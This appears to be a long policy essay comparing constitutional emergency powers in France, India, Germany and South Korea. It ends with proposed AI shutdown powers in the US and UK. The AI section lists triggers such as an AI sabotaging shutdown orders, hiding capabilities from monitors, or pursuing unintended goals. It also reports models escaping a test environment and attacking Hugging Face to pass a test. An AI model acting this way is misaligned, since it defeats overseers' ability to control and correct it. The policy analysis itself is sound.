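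A renewal vote does much less to restrain a government with a loyal majority. Gandhi would almost certainly have won one in 1976 had India's constitution required it, and France's Parliament extended the 2015 emergency six times. A time limit with renewal is therefore most useful when a government would otherwise continue an emergency out of habit rather than determination.

### Could the majority abolish the check?

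Scheppele (2023) argues in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* that governments usually change the law in an emergency rather than abandon it. For example, Gandhi's government added a secrecy rule to MISA, barred review of the emergency declaration and tried to put her election beyond the courts.

These changes explain only part of the outcome in India. The most damaging failure was that detainees lost access to the courts, and the government did this without amending the constitution, by using Article 359, which had been there since 1950. Protecting a check from amendment does not help if the original text already lets the government suspend it. K. T. Shah, a member of the Constituent Assembly, had objected to the Article 359 power during the drafting. He said that letting the executive suspend the right to go to the Supreme Court would mean declaring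 that "your entire Constitution is of no effect", as Johnson recounts.

De Gaulle weakened the National Assembly's power to censure the government without amending the constitution. The Assembly's president refused to admit the censure motion, treating de Gaulle's message to Parliament and his letter to the prime minister as the rules. A legislature can lose a power this way if the constitution leaves a gap and gives the executive the authority to fill it.

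Germany's drafters partly addressed this problem by barring the Joint Committee, a small emergency parliament, from amending the Basic Law. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can still amend most of the emergency articles with a two-thirds majority in each, though a few principles, including human dignity, are beyond amendment. The German rules therefore protect the checks well against the committee, but less well against a broad coalition that no longer cares about them.

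### Could the checkers meet and act?

In both France and India, the legislature met and the courts were open during the emergency, so an inability to meet explains almost nothing about what happened in 1961 or 1975. French deputies sat as of right, and both Indian Houses opened their debate within four weeks of the proclamation. The Indian government had jailed some members, but their absence did not decide the Lok Sabha vote.

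Whether an institution had the authority to act explains much more than whether it could meet. French deputies could discuss the emergency but not end it, and they lost the power to dismiss the government just when they wanted to use it. Indian detainees could reach a judge, but the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hear their cases. Drafters who guarantee that a body can meet should therefore also specify what it can decide.

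A parliament's ability to meet would matter more in a war. Chevallier doubted that most of Article 16's guarantees could operate after a sudden nuclear defeat, and he thought a surviving president would then have to act outside formal legality. Germany created its Joint Committee for a situation like this, but the committee has never been tested in a war, so it is unknown whether its 48 members could gather and vote.

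Johnson observes that France's consultations take place at the start of an emergency, when people are most afraid and pressure to support the leader is strongest. (He also writes that the institutions consulted must agree, but Article 16 only requires the president to consult them.) He prefers a later check, once people have had time to calm down. But a later vote is a better check only if the government cannot change the conditions for it in the meantime. India's Parliament voted four weeks after the proclamation, and the government had used those weeks to arrest opponents and censor the press.

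A lack of authority best explains the French result. The Constitutional Council was fairly independent and the Assembly was increasingly hostile, but neither could end the emergency. India's Parliament had that authority, so its dependence on Gandhi explains more there. De Gaulle's emergency and India's earlier ones lasted as long as they did partly because they could continue without renewal. The power to amend the constitution mattered most for Gandhi's election case and for judicial review of her declaration.

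### Did the text matter, or only the politics?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, whom Johnson quotes, doubt that constitutional wording decides much. They note that executives have come to dominate some countries with emergency clauses but not others. They think that "other variables probably dominate", such as a country's stage of development or its exposure to economic shocks. On this view, the three outcomes depended on how restrained the leaders were, how much their parties supported them and what the public would accept.

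Much in the cases suggests that limits on emergency powers depend on people as well as constitutional text. Article 16 would have allowed de Gaulle to go much further than he did. Chevallier asks how René Coty or Jules Grévy, earlier presidents with a much more modest idea of the office, would have interpreted it, and concludes that people bring constitutional formulas to life. In India, Parliament approved the Emergency because Congress members followed their leader, Indira Gandhi, and it ended after voters rejected her. The government had also lifted the earlier emergency in 1968 under public pressure. In West Germany in 1977, Schmidt brought opposition leaders into his crisis staff although no rule required it.

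The legal scholar Mark Tushnet, whose work Johnson discusses, makes a related argument that political controls protect civil liberties better than legal ones, even in an emergency. Legal controls rely on judges to decide whether a measure violates rights, while political controls come from parties, permanent officials and voters. India is a strong example, because its Supreme Court failed to protect detainees in 1976, and in 1977 voters removed the government that had declared the emergency.

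The wording of an emergency clause affects how well political controls work. Johnson replies to Tushnet that such a clause often lets a government silence its opponents. He overstates this for France, where deputies openly criticised the emergency in the chamber, but he is right about India. Indira Gandhi jailed opposition leaders and censored reports of Parliament, and an emergency clause allowed Parliament to postpone the 1976 election, which might have removed her. Voters eventually restrained her, but by then her government had detained nearly 35,000 people under MISA.

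The best evidence that the text mattered comes from the Conseil d'État's two 1962 rulings on de Gaulle's special military courts. It refused to review the court he had created under Article 16 but annulled the one he had created under a referendum law. The comparison is imperfect because Algeria became independent between the two rulings, and the judges may have felt freer afterwards. But they explained both decisions by the kind of power he had used, and that explanation is consistent with the different outcomes.

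Gandhi's conduct is also evidence that legal texts matter. If they had made no difference, her government would have had little reason to pass three constitutional amendments or to insist on MISA warrants for arrests it could have made anyway. It evidently expected judges and officials to follow the rules. Posner and Vermeule also include the design of legislative and judicial institutions in their list of variables, and constitutions set out much of that design, so their disagreement with people who draft safeguards is smaller than it first appears.

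Other scholars think the text matters but does harm. Katz and McCubbins (2018), in *Constitutions of Exception*, argue that clauses allowing the suspension of a constitution threaten democratic stability, and note that suspensions often interrupt scheduled elections. Johnson believes an explicit emergency clause encourages leaders to overreach, especially when they are about to lose power. Ackerman, who supports a carefully limited emergency regime, accepts that once it exists, officials may want to use it for "middling crises".

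Gandhi's Emergency fits Johnson's argument closely, since she declared it within two weeks of the judgment that threatened her office. But Johnson chose Weimar Germany, France and India because, in his view, emergency powers there had let a dictatorial regime take power at least for a time. Cases chosen for that outcome cannot show how often emergency clauses lead to it. Germany has had a long and detailed clause since 1968 without such a result. Johnson also concedes that the American system he prefers, which has no general emergency clause, works only if presidents respect informal limits.

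The timing of the emergencies in France and India seems to have depended more on politics than on constitutional text. The text seems to explain better than politics what happened to people during them. Whether someone detained in Delhi or interned in France could get a hearing depended heavily on a few provisions about courts and rights, and on how judges read them. Drafters therefore have reason to work hardest on the safeguards that protect individuals. Safeguards meant to stop a determined leader from declaring an emergency will depend more on how many legislators are willing to vote against that leader than on how they are worded.

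### How far three cases can go

The table has 30 verdicts, but they come from only two declared emergencies and one clause that nobody has triggered. The verdicts within a column are not independent. Gandhi's majority in Parliament, for example, was a shared cause of the failure of legislative confirmation, the removal of judicial review and the postponement of the election. Counting these as three separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against those safeguards.

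The dangers were also very different. De Gaulle faced an armed revolt by soldiers, while Gandhi faced protests and a court judgment against her. Germany has had terrorism and floods but no invasion. A safeguard that restrains a government during protests might be useless or dangerous in a war. The German rules that look best on paper are the ones written for war.

The governments also differed in how much parliamentary support they had. In India, Congress and its allies had more than two-thirds of the votes in both Houses. De Gaulle could not rely on the Assembly in the same way, and most German governments since 1969 would have needed opposition votes to reach two-thirds. India's clause might have worked better with a divided Parliament, and the German clause might look weaker if one party held two-thirds of the Bundestag.

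The four explanations overlap too much in these cases to be fully separated. In India, Parliament depended on the government, the emergency continued if Parliament did nothing, and the majority could change the constitution. In France, Parliament had neither a vote nor an end date, so we can't tell which it needed more. It would help to look at countries where a loyal majority faced an end date it could not extend, or where a hostile legislature had to vote on renewal.

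## Do other countries show the same pattern?

Other countries broadly show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the number of countries studied suggests. Studies of dozens of countries link states of emergency to democratic decline, and link clauses that give the executive more power to worse treatment of citizens. Countries write their own emergency clauses, though, so whatever led a country to adopt a clause may also have caused the harm that followed. South Korea offers a more direct test. In December 2024 its president declared martial law, and within three hours a legislature controlled by his opponents voted to end it.

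### How common are the safeguards?

In Horváth's survey of forty European constitutions, most name the kinds of emergency they cover. Far fewer list the rights a government may not suspend, and only six regulate emergencies in detail.

| What the constitution contains | Constitutions out of 40 |
|---|---|
| An emergency regime for war or armed attack | 30 |
| An emergency regime for internal crises | 25 |
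| An emergency regime for natural disasters | 18 |
| Special rules on restricting rights in an emergency | 25 |
| A list of non-suspendable rights | 12 |
| A list of suspendable rights | 10 |
| Detailed rules, including on duration and extension | 6 |

All twelve lists of non-suspendable rights include the right to life, and eleven include a ban on torture and cruel treatment. Liechtenstein's list largely repeats the minimum in the European Convention on Human Rights, while those of Estonia, Serbia and Ukraine each have more than twenty entries. Fewer lists protect the right to go to court, which Indian detainees needed in 1976. Without that right, a prisoner may have no way to enforce the ban on torture.

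Such counts can hide large differences. Horváth places both France and Germany among the constitutions with no special rules on restricting rights, but for nearly opposite reasons. France's Article 16 lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, while Germany's Basic Law leaves most rights in force during an emergency.

Horváth does not count approval votes, time limits or judicial review. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's worldwide figures, little more than a third of emergency constitutions in 2017 set a time limit and required a legislative vote on any extension, so the lack of a fixed end date in France, India and Germany was not unusual.

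### Which governments break their own rules?

In their study of 853 declarations, Bjørnskov and colleagues counted an emergency as unlawful if the government broke the constitution by declaring it improperly, ignoring constitutional limits while it lasted, or continuing it past the maximum length. They found 115 unlawful cases, about 13% of the total.

Autocratic governments were more likely to break the rules than democratic ones, and emergencies that followed political turmoil were more often unlawful than those that followed natural disasters. Bjørnskov and colleagues also looked separately at 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events. Among these, the risk of rule-breaking was higher in countries that were in recession, had a two-chamber legislature or had a constitution that allowed emergencies on more grounds. Requiring the second chamber's approval was also associated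 with a higher risk.

The last result conflicts with the expectation that a second vote adds restraint. This may be partly because of how the study counts violations. A constitution that requires two votes gives a government two chances to break it, while a clause like Article 16, which requires no vote and sets no time limit, is hard to violate.

This explanation does not fit the result on grounds, because a longer list of permitted grounds should make a declaration harder to fault. Governments with many grounds to choose from may be tempted to declare emergencies in more doubtful situations. But with only 97 emergencies, a few countries could account for either result.

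One of these findings reversed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency clauses. An unlawful emergency is therefore a poor measure of danger to democracy, since the government may only have closed restaurants without first holding a required vote.

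### Do wider powers help in a disaster?

Governments justify emergency powers partly by saying that they save lives. Natural disasters test this claim more fairly than revolts do, because governments do not cause earthquakes. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) used data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They included a country in any year when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of its people, for up to 1,511 observations. They compared the number of people killed, adjusting for the number affected, the country's population and income, its form of government and other factors.

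The study scored each clause on the index's six elements, separating the ease of declaring an emergency from the powers gained.

More people died where the clause gave the executive more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this link. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths overall, but it did affect deaths in sudden disasters such as earthquakes and floods. For these disasters, the estimates imply that 15% of the people affected died where an emergency was easiest to declare. That looks too high to take literally, since a large flood can affect millions of people and kill hundreds.

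Basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare, and the effect grew with the severity of the disaster. In severe disasters, governments whose emergency clauses gave them more power also committed more violations of people's physical integrity, such as torture.

Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected wider emergency powers to be associated with more deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their 2024 book, *State of Emergency*, gives the example of Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. When a hurricane struck soon afterwards, he used it to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he then ruled for decades. They also suggest that governments with more discretion may hinder private relief. After disasters, regulation and public spending grew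 more where the emergency clause gave the executive more power.

The results were much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which is a problem for both explanations. If using the powers caused the deaths, the link should be stronger where a government had obtained them. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that some governments use declared emergencies well and others abuse them, which would make any average effect hard to detect. But the finding also fits a simpler possibility, that permissive clauses are common in countries whose governments handle disasters badly for other reasons.

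### Emergencies and democratic decline

The best-known estimate of the danger to democracy comes from Lührmann and Rooney. Using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, their paper *Autocratization by Decree* found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a democracy with a 4% chance of beginning to decline in a given year would have a 7% chance under an emergency.

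Lührmann and Rooney had earlier published a lower figure, 59%, in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They measured decline using ratings by more than 3,000 country experts and found 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They adjusted the estimate for economic development, inequality and other factors. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

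The estimate changed from 59% to 75% between versions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is the same in both. The reason for the link is less clear. An emergency can give a leader the means to dismantle democracy, but a leader who already intends to do so also has a motive to declare one. A coup attempt or an insurgency can also lead to both an emergency and democratic decline without one causing the other.

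Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* compares emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 by type of crisis. Emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over human-caused domestic events were. If emergency powers alone were enough to damage a democracy, the emergencies declared after disasters should have led to some decline too. The political situation in which a leader takes the powers also seems to matter.

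Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and certain kinds of emergency clause. This fits India, where the government controlled promotion to chief justice and jailed the opposition's leaders. It also supports the view that constitutional text and politics both matter, though it cannot show how much each contributes.

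*Autocratisation and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) examined five formerly stable democracies that had declined: South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Hungary comes closest to Gandhi's method of changing the rules during an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's summary of the research, *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions to widen its powers and reduce oversight. From 2015 it governed under successive emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, often using powers unrelated to the crisis.

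Turkey's emergency began with a real danger, as France's did. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to issue decrees with the force of law. By 2019 his government had fired more than 140,000 people and jailed more than 40,000, according to Good Authority. Turkey also replaced its parliamentary system with a presidential one while the emergency restricted political activity and debate. A real danger therefore does not guarantee the restraint de Gaulle showed in 1961.

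Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries where democracy had already weakened, so their comparison cannot show how often emergencies have this effect. They note that many democracies have survived emergencies.

### Why the numbers cannot settle the question

These studies do not compare countries that differ only in their emergency clauses, because the history that shapes a clause also shapes how people behave under it. West Germany wrote strict rules because its politicians remembered Weimar, and the same memory may have made them cautious about emergency powers whatever the rules said. A country with a long record of military rule may have both a permissive clause and generals who are ready to use it. Adjusting statistically for income or form of government removes only part of these differences between countries.

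Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether dangerous surroundings might explain the deaths, as they could if countries with frequent disasters wrote more permissive clauses. They found almost no correlation between how much a country suffered from disasters and how much power its clause gave the executive. Geography is therefore an unlikely explanation, but weak courts or a long tradition of strong presidents could still be responsible.

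Governments also choose when to declare an emergency. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) found no significant association between a country's COVID-19 deaths and its decision to declare one. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region had, and if their political systems lay between democracy and autocracy. Many acted before the disease had spread locally, so they may have been preparing sensibly. But a comparison of countries that did and did not declare an emergency is still partly a comparison of different kinds of government.

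Older studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite a 1996 study by Davenport that found governments were less willing to use repression where the constitution had an emergency clause. They also cite a 2004 study by Keith and Poe that found more human rights abuses where the clause put tighter limits on the executive. This may be because countries with a history of abuse write stricter limits; the limits themselves probably do not cause abuse.

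Studying one country before and after it changes its clause would help, but neither India nor France has declared an emergency under its amended clause. Hungary has, but the same government both widened the powers and used them.

Better data may help with other parts of the problem. Stewart's *EmPower Data* (2024), introduced in a 2026 article about defining martial law, records declarations of emergency and martial law worldwide from 1995 to 2022 and, where possible, the places they targeted. Researchers could use it to separate a curfew in one province from a nationwide emergency. More detailed records still won't remove the problem that governments choose both their emergency clauses and when to declare emergencies.

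### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

Under Article 77 of South Korea's 1987 constitution, the president can proclaim martial law without a vote if war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency requires the use of military force. The president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly, or 151 of 300, demand it.

President Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative party had won only 108 seats in the April 2024 election. The opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly, which rejected his budget, moved to impeach several officials and passed bills for an investigation of his wife. For months, Yoon had talked of declaring martial law. At a dinner in March, the defence minister and the head of the intelligence service reportedly objected to the idea. By September, Yoon had transferred the defence minister to another post and replaced him with a supporter of the plan.

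At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law on television. He accused the Democratic Party of "anti-state activities" and of running a legislative dictatorship. There was no war, and his complaints were mostly about how the Assembly had used its ordinary powers. The order that followed banned political activity, including Assembly sessions, and restricted the press. Yoon also ordered the arrest of political opponents, including the leaders of both main parties.

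The people planning martial law knew that the Assembly could end it. In February 2017, during an earlier presidential crisis, a military command secretly wrote a plan that included arresting members so that the Assembly could not reach the number needed to lift martial law. In 2024 Yoon sent troops and police to the Assembly building. Members broke through the blockade, and at 1.02 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law.

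Yoon and his Cabinet lifted martial law at 4.30 a.m., almost three and a half hours after the vote. Article 77 requires the president to obey the Assembly but sets no deadline. The delay turned out to be harmless, but during it Yoon still commanded soldiers, and the Assembly could not lift martial law for him.

Removing Yoon took longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of his party boycotted it and only 195 members took part. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which suspended him from office. Even if every member outside his party supported the motion, at least 12 members of his party must have voted for it.

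Between the two votes, Yoon defended the declaration as an "act of governance", an argument that resembles the French doctrine of acts of government, which had kept de Gaulle's decision out of court. South Korea's Constitutional Court examined Yoon's declaration anyway, and on 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove him. They found that the decree had no legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press).

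One of those procedures was a Cabinet discussion. Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he simply told them what he had decided. He failed to call nine others or notified them too late. Indira Gandhi had bypassed her Cabinet in much the same way, but a rule of business allowed her to. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for infringing his ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation to hide this, and using presidential guards to resist arrest.

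In the most serious case, a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection in February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced his former defence minister to 30 years. Yoon's appeal was still pending in July. India's special courts, by contrast, held no trials.

### Why did the vote work in Seoul when it had failed in Delhi?

The simplest difference is that Yoon's opponents held a majority and could end martial law without his party's votes, whereas only 59 members of the Lok Sabha had voted against Gandhi's Emergency. South Korea's clause might have done little against a president whose party controlled the Assembly. Yoon's party was loyal enough to boycott the first impeachment vote, four days after he had sent troops to the legislature.

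The voting rule also mattered, because the 190 members in the chamber were enough to meet the 151-vote threshold but not the 200 votes that a two-thirds rule would have required. Drafters who want a large majority to approve an emergency should therefore let a smaller one end it, as India has done since 1979.

South Korea's legislators also voted before the arrests and press restrictions could take full effect, while Gandhi's government had four weeks to prepare for the vote in India's parliament. The difference is further evidence against Johnson's preference for a later check.

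Even so, the vote almost didn't happen. If soldiers had kept 40 of the 190 members out, the motion would have failed. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's summary, Dagan and Benvenisty attribute the outcome to the public's rapid mobilisation, the efforts of the Assembly's staff and some hesitation in the security forces. No constitution can guarantee these things. The planners' interest in blocking a quorum also reveals a weakness in the clause. Since martial law continues unless the Assembly acts, a president gains by preventing members from meeting. If martial law lapsed after a day or two without the Assembly's approval, a blockade would work against him. He could still try to arrest enough opponents to win the vote, so members would also need protection from arrest.

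The clause did give the members who got through the authority to act decisively, which French deputies had lacked in September 1961. The two crises differed in many ways, but of the explanations drawn from France and India, the South Korean case most strongly supports the one based on a legislature's legal authority to act. The Assembly had that authority and used it before dawn.

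## What emergency powers over AI are being proposed, and what limits do they carry?

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. None of the three main proposals would require a legislature to approve a shutdown order, and only one sets a time limit. The US government can also restrict some AI models under existing law, and did so in 2026.

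In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026). A third proposal is a policy blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026.

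| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in the House of Representatives, July 2026 | Debated in the Commons, June 2026; a peer proposed similar powers in September | Policy proposal |
| Covers | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Data centres, and AI systems they make available to many people or to essential services | Developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in the past year |
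| Trigger | A listed incident, such as loss of control, has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped to compromise a computer network or system, creating a catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm that the safety standards do not address |
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State | Senior officials named in the statute |
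| What they may order | Proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | Shutdown of a data centre or AI system | A halt to development, internal use or release; specific fixes; a recall |
| Time limit | Not specified | Not specified | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for an extension |
| Legislative confirmation | None; a report to Congress | None; a report to Parliament within seven days, and an effort to arrange debates | None |
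| Judicial review | The company can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days | The High Court, for enforcement measures; not specified for the shutdown order | A court must approve any extension |

### Having a switch and ordering its use

A kill switch law can require a company to be able to shut down its AI system, and it can also let the government order a shutdown. The requirement applies all the time and leaves the decision to the company. The government's power to order a shutdown is the AI emergency power, and it is the part that an official could misuse.

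Both the American bill and the British clause would also require companies to prepare to carry out such orders. The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. NC12 would make data centres install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime.

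A legislature that distrusted the government could pass the duty without the power, but the duty carries its own risk. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, warned in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

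The version of the bill that Lieu published, dated 13 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order once a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Any of these would count:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
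- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

These thresholds are very uneven. A system can pursue an unintended goal without hurting anyone, so the government could act before a disaster, which is much of the point of an emergency stop. But AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often do small things nobody intended. A literal reading of the definition might cover an agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

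The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and provides no way for anyone else to challenge the order. A hospital that relied on the system, for example, would only receive a notice, if practicable.

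The bill also sets no end date for an order and does not say when the secretary must lift one. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote afterward. An order could therefore continue by default, as the emergencies in France and India did.

Supporters point to an incident in the week the sponsors introduced the bill. According to Computer Weekly, two advanced models escaped from a supposedly secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) identifies the developer as OpenAI. Lieu argued that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that some systems may resist human intervention. In August he urged Congress to pass the bill before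 the end of the year, saying that advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a strong argument for requiring companies to be able to do so. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for the government's power, which matters mainly when a company can't or won't stop a system itself.

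The bill also leaves unclear whether that attack would have triggered the power, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack probably would have, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. Congress could easily clarify this in the text.

Marlin supports the bill in principle but thinks a shutdown may come too late or miss the target. If an agent has already broken into a network, switching it off does not undo the break-in. Criminals can run open or foreign copies of a model, which no US order can reach. He also objects that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens if a false alarm takes down something critical. The bill does name who decides, but his objection about false alarms is stronger. The bill tells the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure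 when it writes the general rules, but does not expressly repeat this for an emergency order.

### The British amendments

Sobel's clause would let ministers create a shutdown power through regulations. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he argued that data centres are now critical national infrastructure but that the government has no power to "pull the plug" on a dangerous one. He described the power as a last resort against AI-driven cyberattacks and against the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. He said it could be used when things go wrong, or when there is enough evidence that they will.

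The text is narrower than that. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has already caused or contributed to the compromise of a network or information system. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A superintelligent system still in training that nobody outside the company could use would not seem to qualify.

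The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the clause, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the power would help if the government believed that superintelligent AI was being developed in Britain, TechRound reports. The clause would require regular reports to Parliament on such development, but would not make it a ground for a shutdown.

After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and take "all reasonable steps" to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would vote on whether the shutdown should continue. Similarly, France's deputies in 1961 could discuss the emergency but not end it.

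The clause gives the High Court wide powers to cancel or change requirements and award compensation when officials close premises or turn off systems because they believe an operator is breaking the rules. These powers do not cover the original shutdown order. An operator could presumably still challenge that order through ordinary judicial review, but the clause provides no special route or deadline.

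It also does not expressly require proportionality, which matters because a data centre may run many services unrelated to the dangerous system. Shutting one down could cause some of the disruption the power is meant to prevent. An order to a British data centre also could not stop a model running on servers abroad.

Eleven other MPs backed the clause, including two Conservatives. The Commons debated it on 16 June 2026 alongside many other amendments, and MPs voted on only three of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The clause apparently did not make it into the bill, since the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

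The government instead proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models, with sanctions for those that do not comply. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament later that week, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

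Smith objects that the government's clause gives ministers very broad discretion and came so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. She also argues that Britain depends on foreign models and can't risk putting off their developers. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, compared with the United States. She is criticising the inspection power, but a developer might worry at least as much about a minister who could switch off its data centre.

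Other critics want a kill switch but think it is not enough. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the power would solve "half the problem" and that Britain should also rely less on foreign technology, a policy that would benefit his company. Nik Kairinos of the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI told TechRound that if a system has to be switched off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs.

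### ARI's blueprint

ARI proposes binding safety standards for the largest AI developers, with an emergency power for dangers that the standards don't anticipate. Officials could halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release. The power clearly covers a model still in training, which Sobel's clause probably does not.

Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during the court's expedited review, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI leaves open. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm, and its ruling could be appealed.

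The main difference from Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act is that an order under ARI's plan ends unless the government defends it in court, whereas an order under the bill continues unless the company persuades someone to end it. ARI's whole plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The blueprint does not address repeated orders, so officials might issue a new one every three days and never go to court. It also lets an order remain in force until the court rules, and even a few weeks could be very costly for a company whose product was later found safe.

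A government might object that three days is too short to gather evidence about an unfamiliar system, especially when the company holds most of the records. ARI tries to reduce this problem through routine inspections, whose findings could support an emergency order. It also wants developers to state in advance when they would stop development or release, so that officials would rarely need the emergency power.

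ARI's main argument for clear rules is that the government will otherwise improvise. It reports that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also welcomed the Kill Switch Act as "a commonsense safeguard", although that bill has neither the 72-hour limit nor the automatic court hearing.

### Three broader bills in Congress

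Members of Congress have also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

A power to block AI models overlaps with an emergency power but can be used without a crisis. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could refuse without declaring an emergency. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would do little about a crisis soon after it passed.

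### Powers that governments already have

The US government has already restricted access to AI models without a new law. In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Roll Call. The MP Chi Onwurah apparently meant the same measure when she told the Commons that month that the United States had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

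Export controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act does not require a declared emergency, and it exempts most decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. But export controls target foreign access, so they are poorly suited to an American AI system that goes out of control at home.

Several emergency statutes might also apply:

- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977)** lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad. In 2020, federal courts stopped the first Trump administration from using the act against the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because it protects the exchange of information. An AI company could make a similar argument.
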